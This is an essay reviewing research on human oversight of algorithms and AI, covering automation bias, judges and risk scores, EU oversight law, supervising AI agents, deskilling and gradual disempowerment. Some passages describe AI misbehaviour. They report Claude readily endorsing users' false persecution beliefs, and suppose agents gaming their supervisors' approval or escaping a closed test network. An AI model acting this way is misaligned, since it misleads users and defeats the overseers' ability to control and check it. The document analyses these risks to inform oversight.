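Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, tested whether sources help physicians who use an AI assistant. Forty-six physicians working in dermatology each answered 16 questions, then saw an answer from an assistant based on a language model, along with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They judged whether each passage supported the assistant's answer, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8 to 82.6 percent.

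When a physician was wrong and the assistant right, the physician adopted the assistant's answer in 77 percent of cases if at least one source seemed to support it, and in 34 percent if none did. Sources that seemed to support the assistant were helpful in these cases, but harmful when the physician was right and the assistant wrong. Physicians then kept their correct answer in 23 of 25 cases without such a source, but in only 8 of 23 with one. The size of the effect is uncertain because these numbers are small and the researchers did not assign the sources at random.

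The counts that Chanda and colleagues give imply that the assistant alone would have been right in 87.5 percent of the 736 decisions, about five points better than the physicians who had its help. Earlier trials with general physicians had similar results. *AI Consilium* (2026) describes one in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well on its own. In a trial published in 2026, doctors diagnosed better with an AI than with conventional resources, whether the AI gave the first opinion or the second, but not clearly better than the AI alone.

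Another remedy is to make people think before they see or accept the advice. Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos tested this in 2021 with 199 people who had to choose healthier ingredients for meals. Some had to decide for themselves before seeing the AI's suggestion, some had to wait for it, and some saw it only if they asked. These groups followed wrong suggestions less often than people who simply got a suggestion with an explanation. But participants least liked the designs that worked best, and the designs mainly helped people who enjoy thinking hard.

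Thinking first doesn't guarantee that people will keep a correct answer either. The physicians in the dermatology study all wrote down their own answers before they saw the assistant's, and they still gave up correct ones when a source seemed to contradict them.

### Judges who may depart from a risk score

Judges have more authority than almost anyone to overrule an algorithm, and they do overrule it. According to *Judging Risk*, a study of how judges use such tools, Virginia was the first American state to add risk scores to its sentencing guidelines so that the lowest-risk drug and property offenders could receive alternative sentences. Stevenson and Doleac (2024), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that judges there changed their sentences in response to the scores but also departed from the recommendations in systematic ways.

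They measured the influence of the scores much as the Wisconsin researchers did, by comparing people just on either side of a cutoff. In their 2019 working paper, nonviolent offenders whose scores just qualified them to be recommended for diversion were 6 percentage points less likely to go to jail or prison than those who just missed it. Their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. Yet judges diverted fewer than half of all the people the guidelines recommended for diversion.

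Judges departed from the scores most clearly when defendants were young. Young people reoffend more, so they got high scores, but courts have long treated youth as a reason for mercy. Introducing the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older ones. If judges had followed every recommendation, it would have risen by 15 points. The judges could accept that a 19-year-old was likely to reoffend and still think he deserved a lighter sentence. Agrawal, Gans and Goldfarb would call deciding what he deserved "judgment", and the judges still had control over it.

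The judges' discretion also had drawbacks. Stevenson and Doleac found no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration, whereas their simulations suggest that fewer people would have gone to prison if judges had followed the recommendations strictly. In the courts that responded most to the scores, the gap between sentences for Black and white defendants widened, partly because judges were more lenient towards white defendants with high scores than towards Black defendants with the same scores.

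Bail is a better test of whether judges can spot the algorithm's mistakes, because the law gives them a single aim. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied a large mid-Atlantic city where judges may consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again before trial. Between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases using a report that contained risk scores and a recommendation. They overruled 12 percent of recommendations to release the defendant and 54 percent of recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

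A judge may overrule the tool only because she wants to release more people than its designers did. To separate this from her skill at prediction, the researchers compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate:

ΔM = M(judge) − M(tool, if it released the same share of defendants)

M is the share of released defendants who missed court or were arrested again, and a positive ΔM means the tool would have chosen better. The researchers extrapolated from the most lenient judges to estimate what detained defendants would have done if released. They could do this because cases reached judges more or less at random.

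Misconduct was on average 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent, higher under the judges' decisions than under the tool. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the tool, and nearly 70 percent made overrides that were no better than random. The judges had control over the decision but mostly used it in ways that worked against their legal aim, as one would expect from the New York bail simulation.

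The other 10 percent of judges did better than the tool. In a survey, these judges put more weight on defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, none of which the tool considered. The less successful judges put far more weight on demographic factors such as race. They were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which somebody else had been arrested for a serious violent crime while on release.

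The estimates are too imprecise to identify which individual judges use discretion well, so a court couldn't rely on them to leave discretion only to those judges. The judges also had little chance to learn anything the tool had missed. They usually decided from the written report before the hearing. Hearings generally lasted less than five minutes, and the judges typically asked the defendant nothing. If they had time to ask questions, more of them might be able to improve on the tool.

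### What it costs to disagree

A judge who overrules a recommendation may also be blamed if the decision turns out badly. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. A lenient recommendation increased lenient decisions by 30 to 40 percent in cases that could have gone either way. Albright argues that this happens because recommendations change how much blame judges risk for certain decisions. For instance, if a judge releases a man who then commits a crime, she can say that the tool recommended releasing him.

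Elections can further discourage judges from overruling an algorithm. In *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024), judges who faced a competitive election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants just before the vote. Their behavior returned to normal soon afterwards, and there was little change in how many defendants missed court or committed new crimes. The judges had the same formal power to overrule the tool before and after the election, but they seem to have been less willing to use it while voters were paying attention.

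Someone whose employer counts her overrides or asks her to justify each one would also lose some control over the decision, even if she can see that the algorithm is wrong. Explanations of the algorithm's output and training about automation bias would not restore that control.

### Staff who resist the algorithm

Researchers who have watched people at work have often found them resisting algorithms where experiments would suggest they defer. In *Algorithms in practice* (2017), the sociologist Angèle Christin compared newsrooms, where software tracked readers' clicks, with American criminal courts that used risk scores. In both places, she described a gap between what the software was meant to do and what it did. Journalists and legal professionals dragged their feet, gamed the software or criticised it openly.

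For *Technologies of Crime Prediction* (2021), Sarah Brayne and Angèle Christin studied the use of predictive software in a large urban police department and a medium-sized criminal court. They found that police officers and legal professionals feared the software would make their skills less valuable and let managers watch them more closely. Some ignored it, and some obscured the data it relied on. Brayne and Christin concluded that such software moves discretion to less visible parts of an organisation without removing it. For example, an official who can't change a score may still be able to choose what to enter on the form that produces it.

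For *Ghosting the Machine* (2023), Dasha Pruss interviewed 23 judges and other criminal justice officials in Pennsylvania about a new risk tool for sentencing. The judges overwhelmingly ignored the tool and described it as "useless" and "boring". Pruss attributes their attitude to local habits about pre-sentence reports, changes the state's sentencing commission made to the tool after years of opposition, and the poor information judges received about it. She doesn't think they were afraid of automation.

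People can also overrule an algorithm selectively, at least when they have information it lacks. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect see a risk score for each family. For a time, a technical fault produced wrong scores. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) found that the staff were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong. The staff also had the caller's account and the family's records, whereas participants in experiments often have little besides the algorithm's advice.

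These studies show that people do not automatically follow a score they are given. They are less useful for estimating how often people resist, since most of them cover only a few workplaces. The court tools were also fairly crude, and an assistant that writes a fluent, well-sourced opinion about the case is harder to ignore.

Resisting an algorithm is also different from supervising it well. A judge who never reads the score keeps all her control over the decision, but she doesn't catch the tool's mistakes or learn from its correct predictions. If discretion becomes less visible, the defendant may also find it harder to challenge. Lumbroso makes this point about Virginia, where judges did not have to record why they had departed from the score. The racial pattern in their choices emerged only when economists analysed the totals.

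### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

Many governments respond to worries about algorithms by requiring a person to oversee them. Ben Green, who studies public policy and technology at the University of Michigan, examined 41 such policies in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He argued that they can do more harm than good, for roughly these reasons:

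1. The policies allow governments to use algorithms for serious decisions as long as a person can intervene.
2. The evidence suggests that people are bad at the task. They follow wrong advice, and they overrule good advice for poor reasons.
3. The requirement therefore makes a flawed or inappropriate tool look acceptable without making it safe.
4. If the tool causes harm, the overseer takes the blame, although the vendor built the tool and the agency chose to use it.

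The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish had already called an overseer who takes the blame for an algorithm's failures a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. Green wants an agency to show, before it adopts a tool, that an algorithm is suitable for the decision and that the proposed form of oversight works. He wants the public to then be able to review the plan and reject it. He does not want agencies to keep the algorithms and dismiss the overseers.

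The studies of judges support Green's second step on average, but there are exceptions. One in ten bail judges improved on the tool, and the Allegheny County staff were better than chance at recognising wrong scores. Green could answer that an agency with results like these should publish them, which is what he asks for. His argument is therefore much stronger as a case for making agencies prove that oversight works than as a claim that it can't.

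Another reply is that overseers can serve purposes other than catching mistakes. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price list others, such as justifying a decision or treating the people it affects with dignity. A tenant with a broken boiler may value explaining herself to someone, even if landlords who listen to such explanations predict no better than a score. But an agency that employs a person to listen shouldn't present her as a safeguard against errors.

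Johann Laux of the University of Oxford accepts much of Green's diagnosis but thinks better institutions could make oversight work. In an article on institutionalised distrust (2023), he proposes treating overseers as democracies treat officials, by limiting their mandates, having them decide in groups and making them justify what they do. This seems practical for a large agency, but it would take time and money, which agencies often hope to save by using an algorithm.

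Green's fourth step has less evidence behind it, and blame can also shift from the person to the algorithm. Virginia judges told Stevenson and Doleac that they suffer more for releasing someone who reoffends than for locking up someone who wouldn't have. Stevenson and Doleac suggest that a low score may protect a judge from political backlash and so let her be more lenient. A junior employee whose manager expects her to catch every mistake probably gets less protection from a score than a judge does.

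### What European law requires

The European Union relies heavily on human overseers. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects. The right does not apply when a contract makes such a decision necessary, when a law authorises it, or when the person has explicitly consented. In the case of a contract or consent, the organisation must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

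Article 22 covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing. According to guidance from European data protection authorities, an organisation can't avoid it by having someone routinely approve whatever the software produces. The person must have the authority and competence to change the result. The Austrian case therefore depended on the advisers' power to override the score. The courts did not have to determine how often advisers would use this power or whether they would use it well.

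Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The act classes many systems used in hiring, public benefits, policing and the courts as high-risk. Depending on the system, overseers must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system. Another article requires organisations that use these systems to choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

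These duties were due to apply from August 2026, or a year later for AI in regulated products. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (The National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amending law postponed them. Article 14 will now apply from 2 December 2027 to high-risk uses such as hiring and policing, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in regulated products.

Unlike Article 22, Article 14 covers control over the system as well as the decision. It asks makers to enable overseers to stay aware of automation bias, but there is little reason to think awareness is enough. It also doesn't expressly require anyone to test whether overseers catch mistakes, which Green would require. An agency could test this by adding cases with known answers and deliberately wrong advice to an overseer's ordinary work, as long as nobody acted on those cases.

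### Supervising systems that act

A person who receives advice from an algorithm can compare it with her own opinion before she relies on it. Lee and See point out that when automation acts for people, they can observe it only while they are relying on it, because there is nothing to watch when they do the work themselves. They therefore have to risk its mistakes to learn how far to trust it.

AI agents take many more steps than a person can review. If an agent takes 500 steps a day and gets 2 percent of them wrong, it makes ten mistakes a day. A supervisor who inspects every tenth step will find about one of them, perhaps after the agent has taken further steps that depend on it. She can ignore a bad recommendation, but if the agent has already sent a payment or deleted a file, she may not be able to undo it.

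One response is to make the agent ask for approval before it acts. Lumbroso observes that several programs that write software still ask a person to approve or deny a command when she can't realistically work out its consequences in the time she has. She can keep approving these requests without understanding any of them. She then formally controls every decision, but she is in much the same position as an adviser who accepts every score.

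Lumbroso would require a record of each important choice, including what would have led the agent to choose differently. An agent that has to combine two versions of a file might report only that it kept the newer one, which gives a supervisor little to check. If it adds that the older version referred to a part of the program that no longer exists, she can check this, and she knows that if the part does still exist, the older version might be the right one to keep. His examples come from his own projects, and he did not compare them with projects run in other ways, so the benefit is plausible but unproven.

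Records like these matter more when agents supervise other agents. Each agent may learn to produce what its supervisor will approve, which is not quite the same as doing the task well, and the differences can add up before a person sees the result. If the agents' reasons are recorded, that person can check any level directly instead of trusting every agent in between.

Approval and records are useful only while the agent stays within the limits its supervisors have set. An agent that finds a way out of a closed test network, for example, could change files on other people's computers before anyone could approve or refuse the changes.

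People who supervise AI agents have to make more of their decisions in advance. They can restrict which accounts an agent may use and how much it may spend, require approval for steps that nobody can undo, and keep a way to stop the agent that works even if it doesn't follow instructions. This gives them control over the system but not over each decision. The agent will handle most unusual cases without human review, including cases in which a person would have made an exception.

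## Whether long reliance wears away skills and the ability to stop relying

A hospital or an employment office that stops an AI agent still has to do the agent's work. If nobody there knows how any more, the only practical choice is to switch the agent back on. Being able to stop the agent therefore gives people control only if they can manage without it, at least for a while.

### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

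The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, explained how automation can take this ability away. She wrote about industrial plants and aircraft cockpits, where computers did the routine work and people stepped in when something went wrong. Designers had automated the work because they thought operators were unreliable and inefficient, but they left operators the tasks they couldn't work out how to automate, including handling emergencies.

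Bainbridge pointed out that operators' manual control skills deteriorate when they don't use them, so an expert who has spent years watching a computer run a plant may have become a beginner again. An experienced operator can change the plant's output smoothly with a few well-timed adjustments, while a beginner overshoots, corrects too far and overshoots again. The former expert has to take over when something is already wrong with the plant, which requires more skill than an ordinary shift. She also can't easily tell whether a strange reading comes from the fault or from her own clumsy corrections.

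An operator responding to an alarm doesn't know the current state of the plant well either. Operators who ran plants by hand came in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but an alarm leaves no time for this. The computer may also have hidden the early signs of trouble by compensating for the fault until it no longer could.

Watching a computer do the work doesn't maintain an operator's skill. Bainbridge cited experiments in which even highly motivated people couldn't concentrate for more than about half an hour on a display where little happened. Some managers made operators write down the readings to keep them attentive, but people can copy numbers without noticing what they are.

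The problem gets worse as the automation improves. Suppose an operator works 220 shifts a year and her system fails once in 100 shifts, so she has to take over about twice a year. If engineers improve the system until it fails only once in 8,800 shifts, she will face one failure in a 40-year career, with no earlier one to learn from. Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the most investment in training. Managers are unlikely to agree, because those systems seem to need people least.

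She suggested letting operators run the plant by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator. A simulator can't reproduce a fault nobody has thought of, so she wanted training for extreme situations to teach general strategies rather than specific responses. Some operators apparently wanted the practice. At one plant she knew of, operators switched the process to manual on night shifts unless a manager was there.

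A later accident fits her argument closely. In June 2009, ice blocked the airspeed sensors of Air France Flight 447 over the Atlantic, and the autopilot disconnected. The pilots could still have flown the aircraft safely, but they pulled its nose up until it stalled and never recognised the stall. All 228 people on board died. French investigators found that the two co-pilots flying at the time had no training in handling the aircraft manually at high altitude.

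### Forgetting, never learning and having nothing to go back to

Nobody had taught the co-pilots to fly by hand at high altitude, so they had no such skill to forget. Bainbridge expected this problem too. The people who monitored the automated plants of her day had once run them manually, and she warned against expecting the same skills from later generations of operators.

A radiologist who has read scans for 20 years may get worse at it once software marks the tumours for her, but she could probably recover with practice. A trainee who has had the software since her first day may never learn to read a scan unaided, and she has no memory of doing it better. A hospital can also become unable to stop using the software even if its doctors keep their skills. If it has halved its radiology staff because the software saves time, the remaining doctors can't read all the scans without it.

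Refresher practice would help the experienced radiologist, and the trainee needs to spend part of her training without the software. The hospital would have to pay for staff it doesn't normally need. Austria's employment service never became this dependent on its scoring system. When the data protection authority banned the system, the service could obey because its advisers were still assessing job seekers themselves. Obeying would have been much harder after 15 years of full use.

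People can become dependent even on a system that never makes a mistake. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish overreliance, which includes accepting a wrong answer, from overdependence, a pattern of using a system instead of one's own judgment and learning. They note that each can occur without the other. The two can also reinforce each other, since someone who has lost a skill is worse at judging when to trust a system to do the same work.

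### Polish doctors without their software

The best-known evidence that AI makes experts worse comes from colonoscopy, in which doctors look for adenomas, bowel growths that can turn into cancer. At the end of 2021, four Polish centres introduced software that highlights suspicious areas on the screen. Doctors then used it for some examinations and not for others, depending on the date. Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) compared examinations done without the software in the three months before its introduction and the three months after.

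| | Examinations | Found at least one adenoma |
|---|---|---|
| Before, without software | 795 | 28.4% |
| After, without software | 648 | 22.4% |
| After, with software | 734 | 25.3% |

Unaided detection fell by 6 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The fall remained when the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. All 19 doctors were experienced, each having done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

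The last row of the table is a reason for caution. Randomised trials usually find that such software raises detection, but these doctors found fewer adenomas with it than they had found without it a few months earlier. They may have got so much worse that the software couldn't make up the difference, or something else, such as a heavier workload or different patients, may have lowered detection in all examinations that winter. A large wave of COVID-19 reached Poland in early 2022 and could have affected both workload and the mix of patients. Budzyń and colleagues had no comparison centres without the software over the same months, so they couldn't separate these explanations.

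Even if the software caused the fall, the doctors may not have lost any skill. People used to a program pointing things out may look less carefully when it is off, and their attention could recover within days if the program were withdrawn. A better study would randomly choose which doctors get the software and test all the doctors without it at intervals over a year or more.

### Learning with a chatbot

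Researchers can more easily run experiments on whether people acquire a skill in the first place. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) ran one with nearly 1,000 pupils at a Turkish high school, who practised mathematics in one of three ways. Some had only their books and notes, some a chatbot much like ordinary ChatGPT, and some a chatbot that gave hints written with teachers' help but withheld the answers.

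During practice, pupils with the ordinary chatbot scored 48 percent higher than those with only books, and pupils with the hint-giving chatbot scored 127 percent higher. All of them then took an exam without help. The ordinary chatbot group scored 17 percent lower than the book group, and the hint-giving chatbot group scored about the same as the book group. How well people do with a tool is therefore a poor guide to what they have learned from it.

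Judy Hanwen Shen and Alex Tamkin found something similar among adults in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), a study from Anthropic, which makes the AI assistant Claude. They asked 52 software developers to complete tasks with a programming library that was new to them, and gave half of them an AI assistant. In a quiz afterwards, the developers who had used AI averaged 50 percent and the others 67 percent. The AI group had finished the tasks only about two minutes sooner, a difference that could be due to chance. The gap in the quiz was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill they would need to supervise an AI that writes it.

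Using AI may also make people less willing to keep trying on their own. Grace Liu and colleagues (2026) ran randomised experiments on mathematics and reading comprehension with 1,222 people. After about ten minutes with an AI assistant, participants did worse without it than people who had never had it, and they gave up more often. Ten minutes is too short for people to lose a skill such as doing fractions, so the result probably reflects effort or expectations. It still bears on whether people can stop relying on AI, because those who give up quickly without it will tend to go back to it.

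The evidence on memory is thinner. In a trial by André Barcaui (2025), students who had studied a topic with ChatGPT scored 57.5 percent on a surprise test 45 days later, compared with 68.5 percent for students who had studied without it. A more famous experiment from the MIT Media Lab, by Nataliya Kosmyna and colleagues (2025), measured brain activity in 54 people writing essays. Most of those who used ChatGPT couldn't quote a sentence from the essay they had just handed in, while nearly everyone else could. But people remember less of what they did not write, so this doesn't mean that their memory has got worse. Only 18 people came back for the final session, in which they swapped methods, so the experiment provides little evidence about lasting effects.

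Other experiments have found no harm or a clear benefit. Matthias Lehmann, Philipp Cornelius and Fabian Sting ran two preregistered laboratory experiments in which access to a language model made no difference to how much people learned overall. Further analyses suggest this was because students who had the model solve exercises for them covered more topics but understood each one less well, while those who asked it for explanations understood more. Greg Kestin and colleagues (2025) had 194 Harvard students try both an AI tutor and a well-taught physics class. The students learned more from the tutor, and in less time. Kestin's team had designed it to take students through problems one step at a time instead of giving them the solution.

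The results fit together fairly well if learning depends on who does the thinking. People learn little when a chatbot gives them finished answers, but can learn a lot when it makes them work through the problem. When left to themselves, many will ask for the answer, especially at work, where an employer is paying for the result. The experiments lasted from a few minutes to a few months, so they can't show what happens to someone who uses a language model every day for ten years.

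### What people hand over to Claude

Experimenters choose the tasks, so experiments can't show which parts of their lives people would hand over to AI by choice. *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) looked for evidence of this in 1.5 million conversations the public had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. When the paper came out in January 2026, Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, while Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud were at the University of Toronto. Douglas also belonged to the ACS Research Group.

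They call a person "situationally disempowered" to the extent that her beliefs about reality are inaccurate, her value judgments are not authentically her own, or her actions don't fit her values. Their example is someone deciding whether to support a building project that would clear a forest. An assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland, press her into putting economic needs first when she cares more about the forest, or draft a public comment for her that doesn't express her opinion. This definition is closer to a loss of autonomy than of agency, since someone can act effectively on a false belief or on values that aren't hers.

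A conversation rarely reveals a person's values, so Sharma and colleagues mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. Claude models read the conversations and rated this potential as none, mild, moderate or severe. More than 95 percent of their ratings were within one level of a human's, which is a loose standard on a four-level scale.

Severe cases were rare. The most common kind, in which Claude might seriously distort someone's beliefs, occurred in 0.076 percent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In these, Claude usually agreed too readily with what users already suspected, such as that relatives or the government were persecuting them. Sharma and colleagues calculate that a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 of this kind. About 8 percent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had at least moderate potential for some form of disempowerment,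 compared with less than 1 percent of those about software development.

They also looked for signs that the harm had happened. In 0.048 percent of conversations, users seemed to have adopted false beliefs, and some had acted on them by ending relationships or cancelling subscriptions. In 0.018 percent, users had done something that did not fit their values, such as sending a message Claude had written and regretting it. Their expressions of regret included "it wasn't me". These figures are probably too low, because people who regret following Claude's advice may never tell Claude.

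Users tended to like the conversations that could disempower them. In a separate sample of more than 500,000 user-rated conversations, those with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up ratings than average. So did conversations in which users had come to believe something false, but people can't mark down a conversation for misleading them if they don't know that it did. Ratings were below average only where there were signs that users had acted against their own values or made judgments that weren't theirs, and those signs often included regret.

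A company that trained its models only to please users could therefore make the problem worse. Sharma and colleagues tested a model that Anthropic had trained to predict which answers people prefer, and found that it did little to encourage or discourage disempowering answers. In the conversations that users rated, moderate and severe potential for disempowerment became more common between late 2024 and late 2025. The researchers could not determine why, though the kind of people who leave ratings may have changed.

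Some users asked for the exact wording of every message to a romantic partner, sent it, and came back for the next one, over 50 or more exchanges. Others asked whether to shower or eat first. The researchers examined each conversation separately, so they couldn't see whether anyone had become less able to decide over time. People who already struggle with decisions may also be more likely to ask an assistant for help. In about a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance, the user's other sources of support had collapsed. Taking Claude away from these users would not necessarily give them more control over their lives.

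### Gradual disempowerment

If every patient, pupil and office relies on AI a little more each year, and each of them is better off for it, society as a whole could still lose the ability to change direction. Jan Kulveit and colleagues, including Douglas and Duvenaud, made this argument in *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025). It runs roughly as follows:

1. Economies, states and cultures serve people partly because they need people. Firms need workers and customers, governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers, and culture needs human artists and audiences.
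2. As AI gets better and cheaper, it takes over more of these roles. Firms and governments that refuse to use it fall behind their rivals.
3. People then lose the influence they had because others needed them. A strike has no effect on a firm without workers.
4. Losses in one area make it harder to resist losses in another. A government that gets most of its revenue from AI companies, for instance, has less reason to listen to voters and more reason to listen to the companies.
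5. People may eventually be unable to change course at all, even though no AI ever seized power and nobody chose this outcome.

Kulveit and colleagues' account is in some ways a stronger version of Nowotny's paradox, because almost everyone gains from each step but loses in the end. Nowotny had trouble showing that the people who gain control from prediction are the same people who lose it.

The argument includes a supporting comparison to countries that live off oil. Rulers who don't depend on taxes often treat their citizens worse. But Norway was a stable democracy when it found oil and has remained one, so institutions that are strong enough beforehand may survive the change.

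Critics have questioned several of the steps. One objection is that AI systems that do what users want would warn users about the danger and help them organise against it. Kulveit and colleagues can answer that good advice does not remove competition. A firm whose AI warns it about the long-term effects of replacing its staff will still lose customers if it is the only firm that keeps its staff. But governments could change that by agreeing on rules, and better advice might help them agree.

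Another objection, made by the economist Noah Smith in 2024, is that people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI were better at everything. Computing power is limited, so it would go to the tasks where AI has the greatest advantage, leaving the rest to people. Smith accepted that this could fail if AI used so much energy that people could no longer afford what they needed. Critics also point out that people would still own the companies and could still vote. Ownership and voting protect people only as long as governments enforce property rights and respect elections, which is part of what Kulveit and colleagues doubt.

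Each step in the argument is plausible, but nobody has measured how strong it is. A country's people could lose their influence in this way without losing any skills, if no institution needed what they could do. Losing skills would make the loss of influence harder to reverse, since people can't threaten to do without AI if everyone knows they would fail. Sharma and colleagues add that human workers will probably compete with teams of people and AI before they compete with AI alone. If members of these teams mostly pass on what the AI suggests, human values may lose influence while people still officially do the work.

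Organisations can hand over work to AI quickly. In a September 2026 post about measuring the pace of AI development, Anthropic reported that Claude "leads" 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work as of August, up from under 1 percent in February. People still supervised this work, and Anthropic used its own models to rate how much of it Claude led, so the figure is rough and comes from an interested party. It also doesn't show that Anthropic's researchers have lost any skills. But training a researcher takes far longer than six months, so a company moving at this speed won't know whether new recruits can learn to judge research without leading much of it themselves until long after it has handed the work over.

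### How seriously experts take it

The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which Yoshua Bengio chaired and more than 100 experts helped to write, lists human autonomy among the areas where AI poses risks. It describes early evidence that relying on AI tools can weaken critical thinking and encourage automation bias. That evidence includes the Polish colonoscopy study, so the report is not independent support for the claim that doctors lose their skills.

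Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 specialists from 37 countries between September and November 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and can then revise their answers. The specialists rated how much harm each of 24 risks, including loss of agency, might do by 2030, and each chose the three that concerned them most.

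Loss of human agency and autonomy was not among the five most severe risks or the five that experts most often chose as a top concern. Weapons and cyberattacks, dangerous capabilities, and the concentration of power were on both lists. A related risk, overreliance and unsafe use, ranked eighth as a concern but twentieth for severity.

The severity scale may partly explain that gap. A catastrophe meant, for example, over a million deaths or 100 billion dollars in losses, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that experts may find it easier to imagine harm on that scale from security threats than from gradual social change. A slow loss of skill would also probably do most of its damage after 2030. The survey defined loss of agency very broadly, from delegating important decisions to becoming "cognitively enfeebled", so experts who gave it the same rating may have had different things in mind.

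The experts' comments are more informative than their ranking. One worried that people would depend so heavily on millions of interacting AI agents that nobody could turn them off to find out what had gone wrong, which is Bainbridge's problem across a whole economy. Another thought the user was mainly responsible and should learn to delegate better, but still put the chance of a catastrophe at 10 percent, or 5 percent if governments and companies took affordable precautions.

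### The skills people can afford to lose

People have given up many skills without regretting it. Few adults can do long division quickly in their heads, and hardly anyone in a rich country can shoe a horse, but they get better results with calculators and cars. Sharma and colleagues argue that losing the ability to navigate by the stars while gaining GPS doesn't disempower anyone.

A simple calculation supports them. Let A be how well someone does with a tool, U how well she did without it before she came to rely on it, and V how well she would do without it now. If the tool is unavailable for a share q of the time, relying on it improves her results on average when

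(1 − q)(A − U) > q(U − V)

Suppose a doctor used to find adenomas in 28 percent of examinations, and now finds them in 34 percent with software but would find them in only 22 percent without it (the 34 percent is invented). Both new rates are six points from her old one, so she comes out ahead as long as the software works more than half the time. If it fails on one day in 50, her average is nearly 34 percent, and her patients are better off even though her own skill has declined.

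But the calculation assumes that the stakes are no higher on days when the technology fails than on other days, and that everyone knows when it has failed. When the autopilot on Flight 447 failed, 228 lives depended on the pilots' skill. And if the software gradually got worse at recognising one kind of growth, the doctor would have to notice this herself.

Ibrahim and colleagues have another answer to the comparison with arithmetic. Calculators are highly reliable and replace one narrow skill, they argue, whereas language models make mistakes across many fields and may weaken reasoning, writing and judgment together. People also need those abilities to evaluate information, including what the model tells them. The point about mistakes gets weaker as models improve, but people would still need to be able to evaluate information. If Bainbridge was right, better models would give them even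 less practice at catching mistakes.

Someone who relies on a calculator can still notice a wrong answer if she can estimate. She may not be able to multiply 38 by 52 in her head, but she can see that the answer should be about 2,000. If she types an extra zero and the calculator displays 19,760, she will know that something is wrong. The developers who used AI in Shen and Tamkin's experiment were in a worse position, because they did especially badly at finding errors.

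Some of the skills needed to recover from a failure last much longer than others. Stephen Casner and colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator in 2014, taking away the automation step by step. The pilots' instrument scanning and manual control were mostly intact, although many rarely flew by hand. They had more trouble keeping track of where they were without a map display and working out what to do when instruments failed. Bainbridge had expected both manual and mental skills to fade. If Casner's result holds more widely, an organisation with limited time for practice should spend more of it on diagnosing problems than on routine tasks.

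Not everyone needs these skills. Most people can't perform surgery, and they lose no control over their health as long as enough surgeons can. In the late 1990s, the US Naval Academy stopped requiring its students to learn to navigate by the stars. It brought the requirement back in 2015, partly because an enemy might disable GPS, and was able to because some people still knew how to teach the skill. A second AI system can also check the first, so that people don't have to catch as many errors themselves. But two systems trained on similar data may make the same mistake, and when they disagree, someone has to be able to judge which one is right.

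People may also want to change a system's goal while it is working as intended. After ten years, an employment office could decide to help the people with the worst prospects rather than those with middling ones, though no failure would prompt the decision. Staff would need to know things about their clients that the scores leave out and be able to think of help that the system doesn't offer. The office could test whether staff still have this knowledge and ability by having them assess a random sample of clients every year without seeing the scores.

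## Whether choosing to depend on a system is a loss of autonomy

People can keep a skill and still choose not to use it. Suppose the heart patient with the 12 percent score understands her options, thinks about them for an evening, and then tells her doctor to follow the clinic's rule for her treatment, now and in future. She has handed over a series of decisions. Whether she has also given up any autonomy depends on what it takes for a person to govern herself.

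One answer is that people who choose to depend on a system lose no autonomy, because they delegate for reasons of their own. A woman who hires a lawyer to contest a will is pursuing her own aim, and she would be less likely to achieve it if she argued the case herself. The Cosmos Institute's *Is algorithmic mediation always bad for autonomy?* defends a qualified version of this answer, in which outside aids support autonomy when they strengthen people's ability to deliberate, understand and judge, and erode it when they weaken those abilities.

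The opposite view is that people who choose to depend on a system still lose autonomy. Immanuel Kant complained in a 1784 essay about people who let a book think for them, a pastor act as their conscience and a doctor choose their diet. The American philosopher Robert Paul Wolff argued in 1970 that an autonomous person may do what someone tells her, but not merely because he told her to. Wolff thought that patients who let a doctor decide their treatment give up autonomy over their health, although he accepted that this could be reasonable.

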